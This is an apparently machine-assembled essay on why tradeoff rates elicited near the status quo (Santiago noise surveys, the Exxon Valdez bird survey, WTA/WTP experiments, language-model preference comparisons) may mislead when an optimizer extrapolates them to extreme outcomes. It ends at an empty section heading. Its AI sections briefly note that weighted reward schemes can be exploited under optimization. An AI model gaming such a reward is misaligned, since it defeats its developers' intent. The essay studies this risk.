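# Extrapolating local tradeoff judgments between goods to extreme allocations

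## Tradeoff rates, weights and the argument against extending them

People can usually say roughly how much of one thing they value they would give up for more of another. A family looking for a flat, for example, may accept a longer commute if the flat is quiet. Economists, regulators and developers of AI systems collect such judgments and turn them into numbers, which they use to rank whole outcomes. But the judgments concern situations close to the ones people live in, so problems arise when the numbers are used to rank outcomes far from those situations. The problems get worse when a powerful optimizer, a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome it can bring about, acts on the ranking.

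The example of the flat comes from a study in Santiago, Chile, *Valuing Noise Level Reductions in a Residential Location Context* (Galilea and Ortúzar, 2003). The households of 150 flats each received eight cards describing homes by rent, noise, orientation to the sun and each worker's travel time, and each family ranked its cards together. Noise ran from 1 (as quiet as the countryside) to 10 (unbearable). In the model fitted to the rankings, one more point of noise lowers a home's score by 0.6609, and one more minute of commuting per week, summed over the household's workers, lowers it by 0.00628. The ratio is about 105, so a typical family would accept about 105 extra minutes of commuting a week for a home one point quieter. For two people who each travel to work five times a week, that is about ten minutes a trip.

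Here, a good is anything that counts in favour of an outcome for its own sake, or that an objective treats that way, such as quiet, free time, health or friendship. An allocation specifies how much of each good an outcome contains, and the status quo is the allocation people live with now. The 105 minutes are a tradeoff rate, the amount of one good that a person would give up for one more unit of another at a given allocation. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution.

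### From a rate to a weight

Let x be the quiet of a home, in points below the unbearable ten, and y the minutes per week that the household does not spend commuting. A value function is a rule that gives each allocation a number, higher for better allocations. The simplest one is a weighted sum,

V = ax + by,

in which the fixed numbers a and b are the weights. Suppose the family gains a little quiet, Δx, and gives up just enough time, Δy, to leave V where it was. Then aΔx = bΔy, so Δy/Δx = a/b. With the Santiago weights that is 0.6609/0.00628, or 105 minutes a point.

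Under a weighted sum, the tradeoff rate does not depend on x or y. It is the same in a silent house as beside a motorway, and the same for a family with free evenings as for one with no spare time. Most other value functions have curvature, meaning that the rate, (∂V/∂x)/(∂V/∂y), changes as the amounts change.

The formula assumes that the tradeoff rate is constant. No family in Santiago said it was, and the cards gave them little chance to. Noise and travel time on the cards were 15% above or below the household's own, and rent 10%, so a family that graded its flat at 5 for noise saw cards at about 4.25 and 5.75. Yet the formula equates the full nine points from unbearable to countryside with 947 minutes of commuting a week, or nearly sixteen hours. The survey could not have detected curvature in the value of quiet either, because each feature took only two levels and, as Galilea and Ortúzar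 note, "quadratic effects cannot be estimated" from such a design. Forty households ranked their cards as if only one feature mattered, mostly sun or rent. Galilea and Ortúzar kept them in the model, partly because the narrow range on offer may have made these families look unwilling to trade.

The design did make it possible to test whether one feature changes the importance of another, and some features do. A model with these interactions fits the rankings better, but its estimate for a point of quiet is $23.74 a month, close to the plain weighted sum's $23.54. In the journal version, Galilea and Ortúzar (2005) describe the willingness to pay as "almost invariant" across models. So a weighted sum can be wrong about how features combine in people's values and still give a good tradeoff rate for homes like their own.

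### How rates are collected

There are several ways to elicit people's tradeoff rates. The most direct is contingent valuation, in which a survey describes a change in something that isn't sold and asks what respondents would pay for it, or what payment would make up for going without it. One question in the OECD's handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2018) is roughly "Would you pay £5 a year in extra tax for a better landscape around Stonehenge?" Economists have argued about the method for decades. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an expert panel appointed by a US agency concluded in 1993 that careful surveys were reliable enough for damage claims in court, but the economist Jerry Hausman still called the method "hopeless" in 2012. It can work well when respondents know the trade from experience. The OECD handbook describes a survey of 214 slash-and-burn farmers in the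 Peruvian Amazon, who named the yearly payment they would need to switch a hectare to agroforestry. The average was $138, and experimental data put the income they would lose in the first two years at $144.

In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ in several features, one of which is usually money. According to the OECD, the analyst typically writes the value of an option as a linear index of its features and takes the ratio of two coefficients as the tradeoff rate, or "implicit price". The Santiago cards work similarly, except that respondents rank the options instead of picking one. Analysts usually assume linearity, but the method doesn't require it. In an Italian survey of 1,200 people about new nuclear plants, the plant was 20, 50, 100 or 200 kilometres from the respondent's city, and the analysts estimated a separate coefficient for each distance instead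 of assuming that every kilometre counts the same. Designs like this can detect curvature between the nearest and farthest distances shown.

Other rates come from what people do. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) quotes a textbook-style case from the *New York Times*. If lumberjacks get an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in a thousand of them, then a thousand people would together forgo $1 million to avoid one expected death, and $1 million is the "value of a statistical life". Gelman thinks the lumberjacks are invented. Following the economist Peter Dorman, he denies that the evidence shows workers demanding such premiums, and readers answered him with newer studies that do find them. Governments use the value of a statistical life in policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its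 guidelines for economic analyses, recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates, 21 of them from labour markets, ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. In January 2026 the agency stopped valuing avoided deaths in its rules on fine particles and ozone and called its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

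Developers of AI language models ask for no amounts. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual way to turn such picks into scores. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then fit a reward function that makes the recorded picks as likely as possible. This is the logit model, which researchers applied to urban transport choices long before chatbots existed. The Santiago estimates are also based on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the picks as ground truth. People make them under instructions and time pressure, and may favour a longer answer because it looks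 more helpful.

### Why anyone would add goods up

These numbers would be unnecessary if only one good mattered, but theories that maximize a single total tend to give repellent results when nothing limits the maximizing. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) imagines that pursuing only pleasure with unlimited technology would mean turning all the matter in the universe into nerve tissue in a state of bliss. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a button with a 51% chance of doubling all the well-being in existence and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises the expected total by 2%, so someone maximizing that total would keep pressing. After ten presses, the expected total is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is roughly one in 840.

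Someone who finds such results unacceptable can count other goods besides pleasure, such as knowledge or friendship, but then needs a rule for how much of one good makes up for a loss of another. Refusing to give numbers does not avoid the problem, because a benefit without a price in effect gets a weight of zero in a cost-benefit calculation, as the National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) points out. A weighted sum is the least demanding way to supply the numbers. It needs only one weight per good, which ordinary statistical methods can estimate and critics can inspect.

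AI researchers have begun to use these advantages. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave into 329 separately scored criteria and kept 89 that varied in their experiments. Three smaller models ranked candidate answers. The researchers fitted weights that reproduced the rankings, then used the weighted sum to choose which answers the models would train on. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful and more harmful, so the weights do affect behaviour. The researchers also note that earlier scoring schemes of this sort, with weights set by hand, are known to be exploitable under optimization.

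### The argument in premises

The case against trusting fitted weights at extreme allocations runs as follows.

1. Elicited tradeoff rates describe allocations near the status quo. (Empirical)
2. The rates depend partly on how the question is put. (Empirical)
3. Many value functions fit the same rates equally well, and the weighted sum is only one of them. (Mathematical)
4. Some of those functions disagree sharply about allocations far from the status quo. (Mathematical)
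5. A powerful optimizer that maximizes a weighted sum tends to pick an allocation far from the status quo. (Partly mathematical, partly empirical)
6. No independent reason favours the weighted sum over the other functions that fit. (Philosophical)
7. Therefore the fitted weights are weak evidence that the allocation the optimizer picks is a good one.

The conclusion is that the survey gives little reason to think the chosen allocation is good, not that the allocation is bad.

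Much of the support for the claim about the status quo comes from practitioners. The National Research Council writes that a person's willingness to trade one good for another reflects the amounts that person now has, which makes economic values "inherently time- and context-specific". It adds that valuation should price changes in an ecosystem rather than the whole ecosystem, unless a policy would destroy it. The EPA likewise describes its policies as making marginal changes to relatively small risks. The OECD supports the claim about wording, reporting that yes-or-no questions produce substantially larger values than open-ended ones.

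A second value function for the Santiago families shows how the mathematical premises work. Write x₀ and y₀ for the quiet and free time they have now, and let

W = a·x₀·ln x + b·y₀·ln y.

At the status quo, W gives the same rate as V, 105 minutes a point. For a family at noise grade 5, a 15% shift in quiet changes W's rate by less than a fifth, which is about as large as the statistical error in the study's money value of a point of quiet (a 95% interval of $20.26 to $27.24). If the family's free time is cut to a tenth, the rate for a point of quiet is still 105 minutes under V but only ten and a half under W. As free time approaches zero, W falls without limit, so no gain in quiet can make up for losing all of it, whereas under V a finite gain always can.

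The same gap exists in AI training. Zeng and colleagues observe that in general no unique reward function best fits a set of comparisons, and that fixing the reward of one reference option restores uniqueness. This works for options that people have compared, but it cannot supply judgments about answers unlike any they saw. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly advises reading the comparison model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". In philosophy, Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares theories of choice that fail for tiny probabilities and enormous values to classical mechanics, which works for moderate sizes and speeds but becomes unreliable outside them.

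How far an optimizer goes depends on its power and on the options it has. Maximizing a weighted sum often means putting everything into whichever good yields the most weighted value for the resources available. Gaebler and colleagues used their reward to pick the best answer from a fixed pool that ordinary models had written, which keeps the result close to familiar answers. An optimizer that designs its own options isn't limited in this way, so a small error in the weights may make the outcome much worse. In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that on most plausible moral views, the bulk of achievable value lies in a narrow range of feasible outcomes. Their companion summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, lists the tradeoff between happiness and suffering among the things a future society could get wrong. Their claim is contested in ethics, but the argument above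 doesn't depend on it.

A defender of extrapolation has the strongest reply to the philosophical premise. Some people hold on independent grounds that each additional unit of a good is equally valuable, however much of it there already is. Barrett, for example, describes a person who values each additional happy life as much as the last. Anyone with good reason to believe this about every good in the sum already knows the shape of the value function and needs only the ratio of the weights, which a local survey can provide. Galilea and Ortúzar offer no such reason for their linear model. They began with it because it was the simplest specification, and the figure they finally recommended for Santiago, $1.10 a month for each decibel, came from a more flexible one.

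## How stated values respond to the amount on offer

The Santiago cards changed a home's noise level by only 15%. Other surveys have varied the amount of a good a hundredfold, which makes them a much harder test of fixed weights. If a person's tradeoff rate between money and some good were constant, they would pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as much of the good, as long as they could afford it.

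Economists usually call a stated value scope-sensitive if it rises even slightly with the amount on offer. A scope test checks for such a rise. In an external scope test, each respondent hears about one amount, and researchers compare groups that heard about different amounts. In an internal scope test, each respondent values several amounts.

### Embedding

The dispute began in 1984, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a workshop that Toronto residents would pay hardly more to preserve fish stocks in all of Ontario's lakes than in Muskoka, a small part of the province. He gave no statistical test. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) estimates from Kahneman's graph that the value for all Ontario was 50% higher than the value for Muskoka.

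In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone survey of what they called embedding, where the value people put on a good depends on whether they price it alone or as part of something larger. People in each of three groups said how much they would pay for one class of public goods. Those in the first two groups then said how much of that amount was for narrower classes. The mean answers, which Carson reprints, were as follows.

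| | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People asked only about rescue equipment valued it at $123, while people asked about environmental services first valued it at $14. The three groups gave similar sums for the first good they heard about, even though the first group's good, environmental services, was supposed to include the other two. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, and that their answers did not measure the economic value of the goods.

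Carson thinks ordinary economics explains most of this. Someone who has already paid for a broad programme has less money left, and the rest of the programme may partly substitute for the rescue equipment. The equipment should be worth least to the first group, which considered it last, and most to the third, which heard about nothing else. He adds that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included the disaster programme that interviewers described at length to the second. Both points are fair, but neither provides a single weight for rescue equipment. Its stated value varies almost ninefold depending on which other goods are listed with it, and an optimizer that changes many goods at once also changes that list.

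### The bird survey

The best-known scope test followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon expected the government to base part of its damage claim on contingent valuation, and paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study the method's accuracy. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. Respondents read that waterfowl on the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, were dying in ponds of waste oil. They also read that a proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.

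The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the questionnaire. The versions differed only in the number of birds the nets would save each year (about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and in how they described that number as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl. The team excluded 29% of the 1,205 completed questionnaires, mostly because the respondent gave no figure or rejected the exercise. The last column below shows the mean payment divided by the number of birds.

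| Birds saved each year | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The price of a bird therefore depends almost entirely on how many birds the survey mentions. Suppose an analyst uses that price to value all 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway. At the price from the first version, the birds are worth $340,000 a year to the average household, compared with about $33,000 from the second and about $3,700 from the third. The same kind of shopper answered the same question in each version, and the answers give no basis for choosing among the three prices.

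The answers varied so much from person to person that the survey could have missed a real difference between the groups. A rough 95% interval for the gap in payments between the smallest and largest programmes runs from about −$21 to $37. But even with a $37 gap, a hundredfold increase in birds would raise the payment by less than half, and the price per bird would still fall by a factor of nearly 70. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and later wrote that the result came "much to my surprise".

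In 1993, an expert panel set up by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted careful surveys as evidence for damage claims. The panel also cited the bird survey and wanted future studies to pass a scope test. In an addendum a year later, it explained that a survey is unreliable if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", meaning the damage. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, point out that economists often overlook this wording. The panel cared whether the response was of a plausible size. Statistical significance is a poor guide to that, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant.

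### The case for the surveys

Critics such as the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wrote in 1994 that they knew of no comparable tests by the method's supporters. Carson answered with a list of more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts. Nineteen of these concerned goods that people may value without using, such as farmland in Canada or the survival of sea turtles off North Carolina. Stated values also differ widely between goods. Florida anglers would pay an average of 65 cents for a plan to raise the allowable catch of one fish, while people with rheumatoid arthritis would pay about $5,000 for a treatment. Where researchers could also estimate a value from actual behaviour, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.83 to 0.98 across 616 comparisons.

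This is good evidence against the claim that respondents ignore amounts altogether. It doesn't show how often surveys pass scope tests, since Carson was collecting counterexamples to a sweeping claim. Chung (2025) reports in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* that a later review, by Burrows and colleagues in 2017, found that 27 of 59 studies of non-use values failed external scope tests.

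Carson also criticises the bird survey itself. Shoppers filled in the form on their own in a mall, many of them were young, and their characteristics explained little of what they offered. The questionnaire described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the flyway's population, which makes them sound alike. The netting could also have made the answers similar. In earlier focus groups, many people had estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and Desvousges and colleagues added wording to prevent this. Anyone who still estimated the cost of the nets had no reason to give different answers in the three versions, because all three covered the same ponds.

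A few very large answers also hide some of the response. When Carson used data without the top and bottom 10% of answers, he found a significant rise of about $8.50 for each additional percent of the bird population saved, above a base of about $47. He found a similar pattern in a smaller study by David Schkade and John Payne, who had 87 people think aloud while answering the bird questionnaire. Without the two largest answers, the means in that study are $54, $62 and $88. Carson still concedes that the original survey, taken at face value, supports the critics.

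His corrections matter for the scope test but hardly change the arithmetic above. Going from 2,000 birds to 200,000 raises the payment by 35% to 40% in the trimmed data, and by about 64% in the think-aloud data without the two largest answers. With results like these, a survey can pass the scope test even though its price per bird falls by a factor of 50 or more.

A better defence is that external tests are unfair to respondents. In a foreword to the 2010 reissue of the bird study, Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the study, notes that shoppers normally see the alternatives side by side, whereas people in the survey saw one number of birds and had nothing to compare it with. Lopes and Kipperberg report that when Ian Bateman and colleagues told respondents about the whole set of options in advance, the stated values were sensitive to scope in both internal and external tests. Revealing the options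 one at a time did not always have this effect. This suggests that much embedding comes from people not knowing what else will be on offer. However, no survey can show respondents the full set of options for an optimizer that may bring about outcomes nobody has thought of.

Stated values may also respond weakly to the amount on offer because people really do care less about each additional unit once they have plenty. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a survey on land for giant pandas in which respondents would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares and virtually nothing for another hectare once there were 200. That is plausible for pandas, which need some minimum of space, but harder to believe of the waterfowl, because it would mean that saving the first 0.02% of the population brings nearly all of the benefit. Economic theory still allows it, as Lopes and Kipperberg also cite a proof that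 the response to scope can be arbitrarily small even when preferences are well-behaved.

Diminishing value can explain the survey answers as real valuations, but only if the weights change with the amount on offer. If people care much less about the hundredth thousand birds than about the first thousand, the rate at 2,000 birds is correct there but wrong at 200,000. If they don't, the answers did not measure a rate at all.

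### The adding-up test

An ordinary scope test cannot separate these two possibilities, since it checks only the direction of the response. Diamond therefore proposed a stricter test in 1993. Suppose a programme has two parts, A and B. Then a consistent person's willingness to pay (WTP) should satisfy

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is in place and paid for).

The equation allows for diminishing value, because it measures what B is worth to someone who already has A. A person with any value function, curved or straight, would satisfy it. In the bird survey, people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $78 for 20,000. If another group learned that the first 2,000 were already safe and offered $80 for the other 18,000, the parts would total $160, compared with $78 for the whole, and no value function could produce those answers.

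The test is hard to run properly. The phrase "and paid for" matters because money spent on A is no longer available for B. Researchers who leave it out must assume that the first payment doesn't affect the second, and Carson cites work showing that the adding-up condition can fail without this kind of assumption. The test also needs more versions of a survey, which makes it expensive and therefore rare.

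The main dispute about the adding-up test concerns a 2009 survey by Chapman and colleagues. Desvousges and others repeated the survey with additional versions that split the programme into four steps, and found in 2015 that the values of the steps added up to about three times the value of the whole. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes the debate that followed. In 2020 the economist John Whitehead reanalysed the data and concluded that they could pass the test. He objected that the survey had not asked about the steps in the way the theory requires, so the parts should be expected to exceed the whole. He also thought the data too poor for a firm verdict, because in places the share of people saying yes went up when the price went up, and many still said yes at the highest price.

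Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train replied that Whitehead had made calculation errors, such as treating the sum of medians as the median of the sum. With the errors corrected, they wrote, the test fails in every theoretically valid model of the kind he used that assumes a particular curve. They also examined 15 datasets from Whitehead's own papers and found that 12 had the same problem of yes-answers rising with price. The blog's author thinks this ended the debate.

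The reply looks convincing on the calculations. Whitehead's point about the wording is still valid, but it probably can't explain a threefold gap unless the earlier payments use up much of what people are willing to spend. Some economists argue that households have only a small budget for causes like these, so this is possible. The comparison with Whitehead's other datasets is a problem for both sides, because if such flaws are normal, many surveys of this type are too noisy to show how strongly people respond to amounts.

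Hausman returned to the subject in 2012, in the article where he called the method "hopeless". He listed three lasting faults: the embedding problem, the gap between hypothetical and real payments, and the gap between buying and selling prices. In the same journal, Carson defended contingent valuation as a practical alternative where no prices exist, and Catherine Kling and co-authors considered whether having some number had become better than having none. Timothy Haab and co-authors, including Whitehead, answered in 2013 that Hausman had reviewed the literature selectively. They argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but did not claim that the debate was settled in its favour.

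### How large the response is

Whitehead had earlier suggested measuring the scope elasticity, which is the percentage change in stated value divided by the percentage change in the amount, because it is more informative than a pass or fail result. A weighted sum implies an elasticity of 1, and complete indifference to the amount gives 0. If the elasticity is constant at ε, the payment for an amount Q is proportional to Q^ε and the payment per unit to Q^(ε−1), which falls as Q grows whenever ε is below 1. In the bird survey, the elasticity between the smallest and largest programme is about 0.02.

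Economists have not agreed on how strongly stated values should respond to the amount on offer. Lopes and Kipperberg report that some accept any elasticity significantly above zero, while others suggest thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5. Their own survey asked separate groups in Norway what they would pay for a programme to prevent an Arctic oil spill of one of four sizes. The mean was 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one, the only two sizes whose means differed significantly. The response to spill size became clearer when they accounted for how likely respondents thought the programme was to work.

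The Amazon experiment by Chung at the London School of Economics gives a more favourable result. Its 246 participants, mostly students, watched nine minutes of rainforest scenes, either through a virtual-reality headset in a warm, humid room that smelled of rain or as an ordinary video. Each then said how much they would give to protect 20% of the forest and how much to protect 50%. The mean rose from £6.27 to £10.49 in the video group and from £7.20 to £12.76 in the headset group. The elasticities were 0.576 and 0.588, and the difference between them was not significant.

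Even these engaged participants' answers did not fit a weighted sum. Payments rose to only about 1.7 times their original level when the amount of forest rose to 2.5 times its original level, and in the video group the payment for each one percent of the forest fell from 31p to 21p. Since everyone valued both programmes, some participants may have named a higher second figure just to be consistent. No group only read a text, so the experiment cannot show that the film caused the response. An exploratory result still suggests that vividness matters. The elasticity was 0.011 among headset users who felt least present in the forest and 0.753 among those who felt most present.

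The measured response also depends on how analysts process the answers. Most surveys now ask each person a single yes-or-no question at one price, and analysts estimate the average value from the share who say yes at each price. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) applied six estimation methods to 120 datasets from 51 articles and made 52 comparisons between groups where, in theory, one group should pay more. Nine of these varied the scope of a policy and 17 the size of a health risk, while most of the others concerned hypothetical payments or payment schedules. The differences were significant at the 10% level in 60% and 73% of comparisons with the two methods that assume no particular curve, but in only 26% to 38% with the four that fit a curve.

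Few of the comparisons are about scope, so these percentages are not pass rates for scope tests, and Whitehead and colleagues say they should not be read as a judgment of the method's validity. They do show that the same answers can pass or fail depending on the analyst's choice. That choice also changes the estimated values. In the 99 datasets where all six methods give a positive average, the mean estimate ranges from 332 to 617 in the original currencies. Much of the problem arises because about 23% of respondents still say yes at the top of the price range. To estimate the most those people would pay, the analyst has to assume how the curve continues beyond the highest price anyone was shown.

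There is now little doubt that people usually offer more for a larger amount of a good, at least in well-designed surveys. How much more they offer is much less certain. Chung cited published elasticities for environmental goods between 0.15 and 0.88. If the amount of a good grows a hundredfold, an elasticity of 0.15 doubles its value and one of 0.88 multiplies it by about 58, while a weighted sum multiplies it by 100. Anyone who extrapolates a local rate has to choose among these figures, and passing a scope test is not enough to determine which one is right.

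## How the form of the question changes the rate

In the bird survey, the price of a bird changed with the number of birds on offer. Tradeoff rates also change when the goods and amounts stay the same and only the question differs. Rational theories of choice rule this out by assuming invariance, which means that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. When invariance fails, a weight fitted to people's answers depends partly on the form of the question.

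### Paying and accepting

An improvement can be valued in money in two ways. One is willingness to pay (WTP), which the bird survey measured. The OECD describes the other, willingness to accept (WTA), as the smallest payment that would make up for going without the improvement. Under the weighted sum V = ax + by, with y now standing for money, the two are equal, because Δx units of the good are worth aΔx/b whether a person pays for them or is paid to go without them.

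In experiments, the lowest price at which people will sell a good usually differs from the highest price they will pay for it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each price from zero to $9.25. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. Choosers had no mug and marked whether they would rather receive a mug or each sum in cash. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the money, so differences in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted more than twice as much.

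Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, give the standard model, in which a loss counts λ times as much as a gain. If a mug is worth G dollars to someone who is simply choosing between a mug and cash, then for small sums

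WTA = λG and WTP = G/λ.

The choosers' $3.12 and the sellers' $7.12 give a λ of about 2.3, which predicts that buyers would offer about $1.37. They offered twice that, which suggests that parting with money bothered them much less than parting with a mug. The formula did better in a repeat with 117 students, who saw price tags on the mugs. The medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers. The first two give a λ of 2, which predicts $1.75 for buyers.

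If loss aversion is the right explanation, people at the status quo have one tradeoff rate for giving a good up and another for getting more of it, and both change when the status quo changes. In an earlier experiment by Knetsch, which Kahneman and colleagues describe, 89% of students who had just received a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange. Only 10% of students who had received the chocolate first swapped it for the mug. When a third group could choose freely between the two, 56% took the mug.

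The gap between WTA and WTP is larger for goods that aren't sold in markets. Horowitz and McConnell's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (working paper 1999, journal article 2002) collected 45 studies of goods from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. WTA was on average 7.17 times WTP, although the median ratio was only 2.60. The average was 2.9 for ordinary private goods and 10.4 for public and other non-market goods. Real payments did not produce significantly smaller gaps than hypothetical ones. Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found a lower average ratio, 3.28, and again a larger gap for public goods. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps in studies whose procedures rewarded honest answers, whereas Tuncel and Hammitt found smaller ones.

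A gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can also arise without any error. Michael Hanemann proved in 1991 that it can take any size from zero to infinity, depending on how easily other goods can replace the one in question. Income limits what people can pay for something irreplaceable but not what they can demand to go without it. Suppose a person's well-being is ln y + k, where y is yearly income and k is the benefit of a good with no close substitute. They would pay up to y(1 − e^−k) for the good and would want at least y(e^k − 1) to go without it, so WTA is e^k times WTP. For a minor good, k is close to zero and the two amounts are nearly equal. But someone with an income of $40,000 who would pay up to $20,000 for the good would want at least $40,000 to go without it, entirely because of the curvature of ln y.

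*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested the idea in repeated auctions with 142 students. Some bid to exchange a small piece of candy for a full-sized bar, and others named the payment they would accept for the reverse exchange. The average bid was 40 cents in both the first and third rounds, while the average payment demanded fell from 51 cents to 39. The students then bid on exchanges between an ordinary meal and one screened for dangerous bacteria, and had to eat whichever meal they ended up with. In the sessions about one common bacterium, *Campylobacter*, the average student in the last four of 20 rounds would pay $0.86 for the safer meal but wanted $3.03 to give it up. These results fit Hanemann's prediction, since candy bars have close substitutes and health does not.

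However, typical gaps are probably too large for scarce substitutes to explain. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, use a formula by Robert Sugden, which implies that when a consistent person's income rises by a dollar, their WTP for the good rises by about 1 − WTP/WTA. Someone whose WTA for a mug is three times their WTP would therefore be willing to spend about $67 of a $100 lottery prize on the mug. At the average ratio of seven, they would be willing to spend about 86 cents of every extra dollar on the good being studied. Comparisons of richer and poorer respondents find far smaller increases in WTP.

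Loss aversion also has problems as an explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices. Chapman and colleagues had 4,000 American adults both buy and sell lottery tickets. Selling prices were higher, as usual, but people with a larger gap were no more loss-averse in other gambles. A person's selling price also barely predicted their buying price, so an analyst cannot convert one into the other with a standard factor. These results fit the theory that people are unsure what a ticket is worth and act cautiously, asking the top of their range when they sell and offering the bottom when they buy. If so, the gap measures how unsure people are about the rate.

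The best evidence for the survey method comes from Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*. They asked a single yes-or-no question about protecting wetlands in northern Quebec, with a mandatory payment. Among respondents who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, willingness to accept was 1.0 to 1.2 times willingness to pay. Among those who doubted it, the ratio was implausibly large and imprecise. Respondents were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may differ in other ways. But if the result holds, the two amounts can be close when people think their answers matter. It would be hard to convince respondents of this for an allocation that no government could bring about today.

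The choice between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) matters most when an optimizer takes goods away. WTA is usually the appropriate measure of a loss, but Vossler and colleagues cite a search of a large database of environmental valuations that found fourteen times as many studies of WTP as of WTA. Weights based on WTP studies will tend to undervalue the goods that people lose.

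### Choosing and matching

People can reveal a tradeoff rate by choosing between two options or by what psychologists call matching, which means filling in a number that makes the options equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic 2012, first published in 1988) compared the two methods with a question about road safety in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents preferred the programme that saved more lives.

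Other respondents saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who put the cost of the more effective programme at $40 million must think it worse than the cheaper one at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of these answers favoured the programme that most choosers had picked.

The more effective programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 a life. Two-thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked this one, which implies that they valued a life at more than that. Nearly all the people who did the matching task valued it at less. An analyst who fits a weight to the choices will therefore rank road programmes differently from one who uses the matches.

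The usual explanation is that people need a reason for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is an easy one to give. Matching makes them compare quantities, so they give cost more attention. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* also reports that the most important feature counted for more when people chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Ratings on a scale fell in between. The comparisons used to train language models are choices, so a reward function fitted to them may overweight whichever quality of an answer seems most important.

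Asking people to price options can even reverse the preference they show when choosing between them. In experiments that Slovic began with Sarah Lichtenstein in the early 1970s, people compared a likely small prize with an unlikely large one, for example an 8-in-9 chance of $4 with a 1-in-9 chance of $40. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion caused the reversals, but the reversals persisted in experiments they published in 1979 that were meant to remove such causes. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prizes and away from the odds.

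Curvature explains the gap between paying and accepting but not these reversals, because a value function, whether straight or curved, ranks the two bets in one order. If the choices and the prices give opposite orders, the analyst has to decide which set of answers to ignore.

### Anchors

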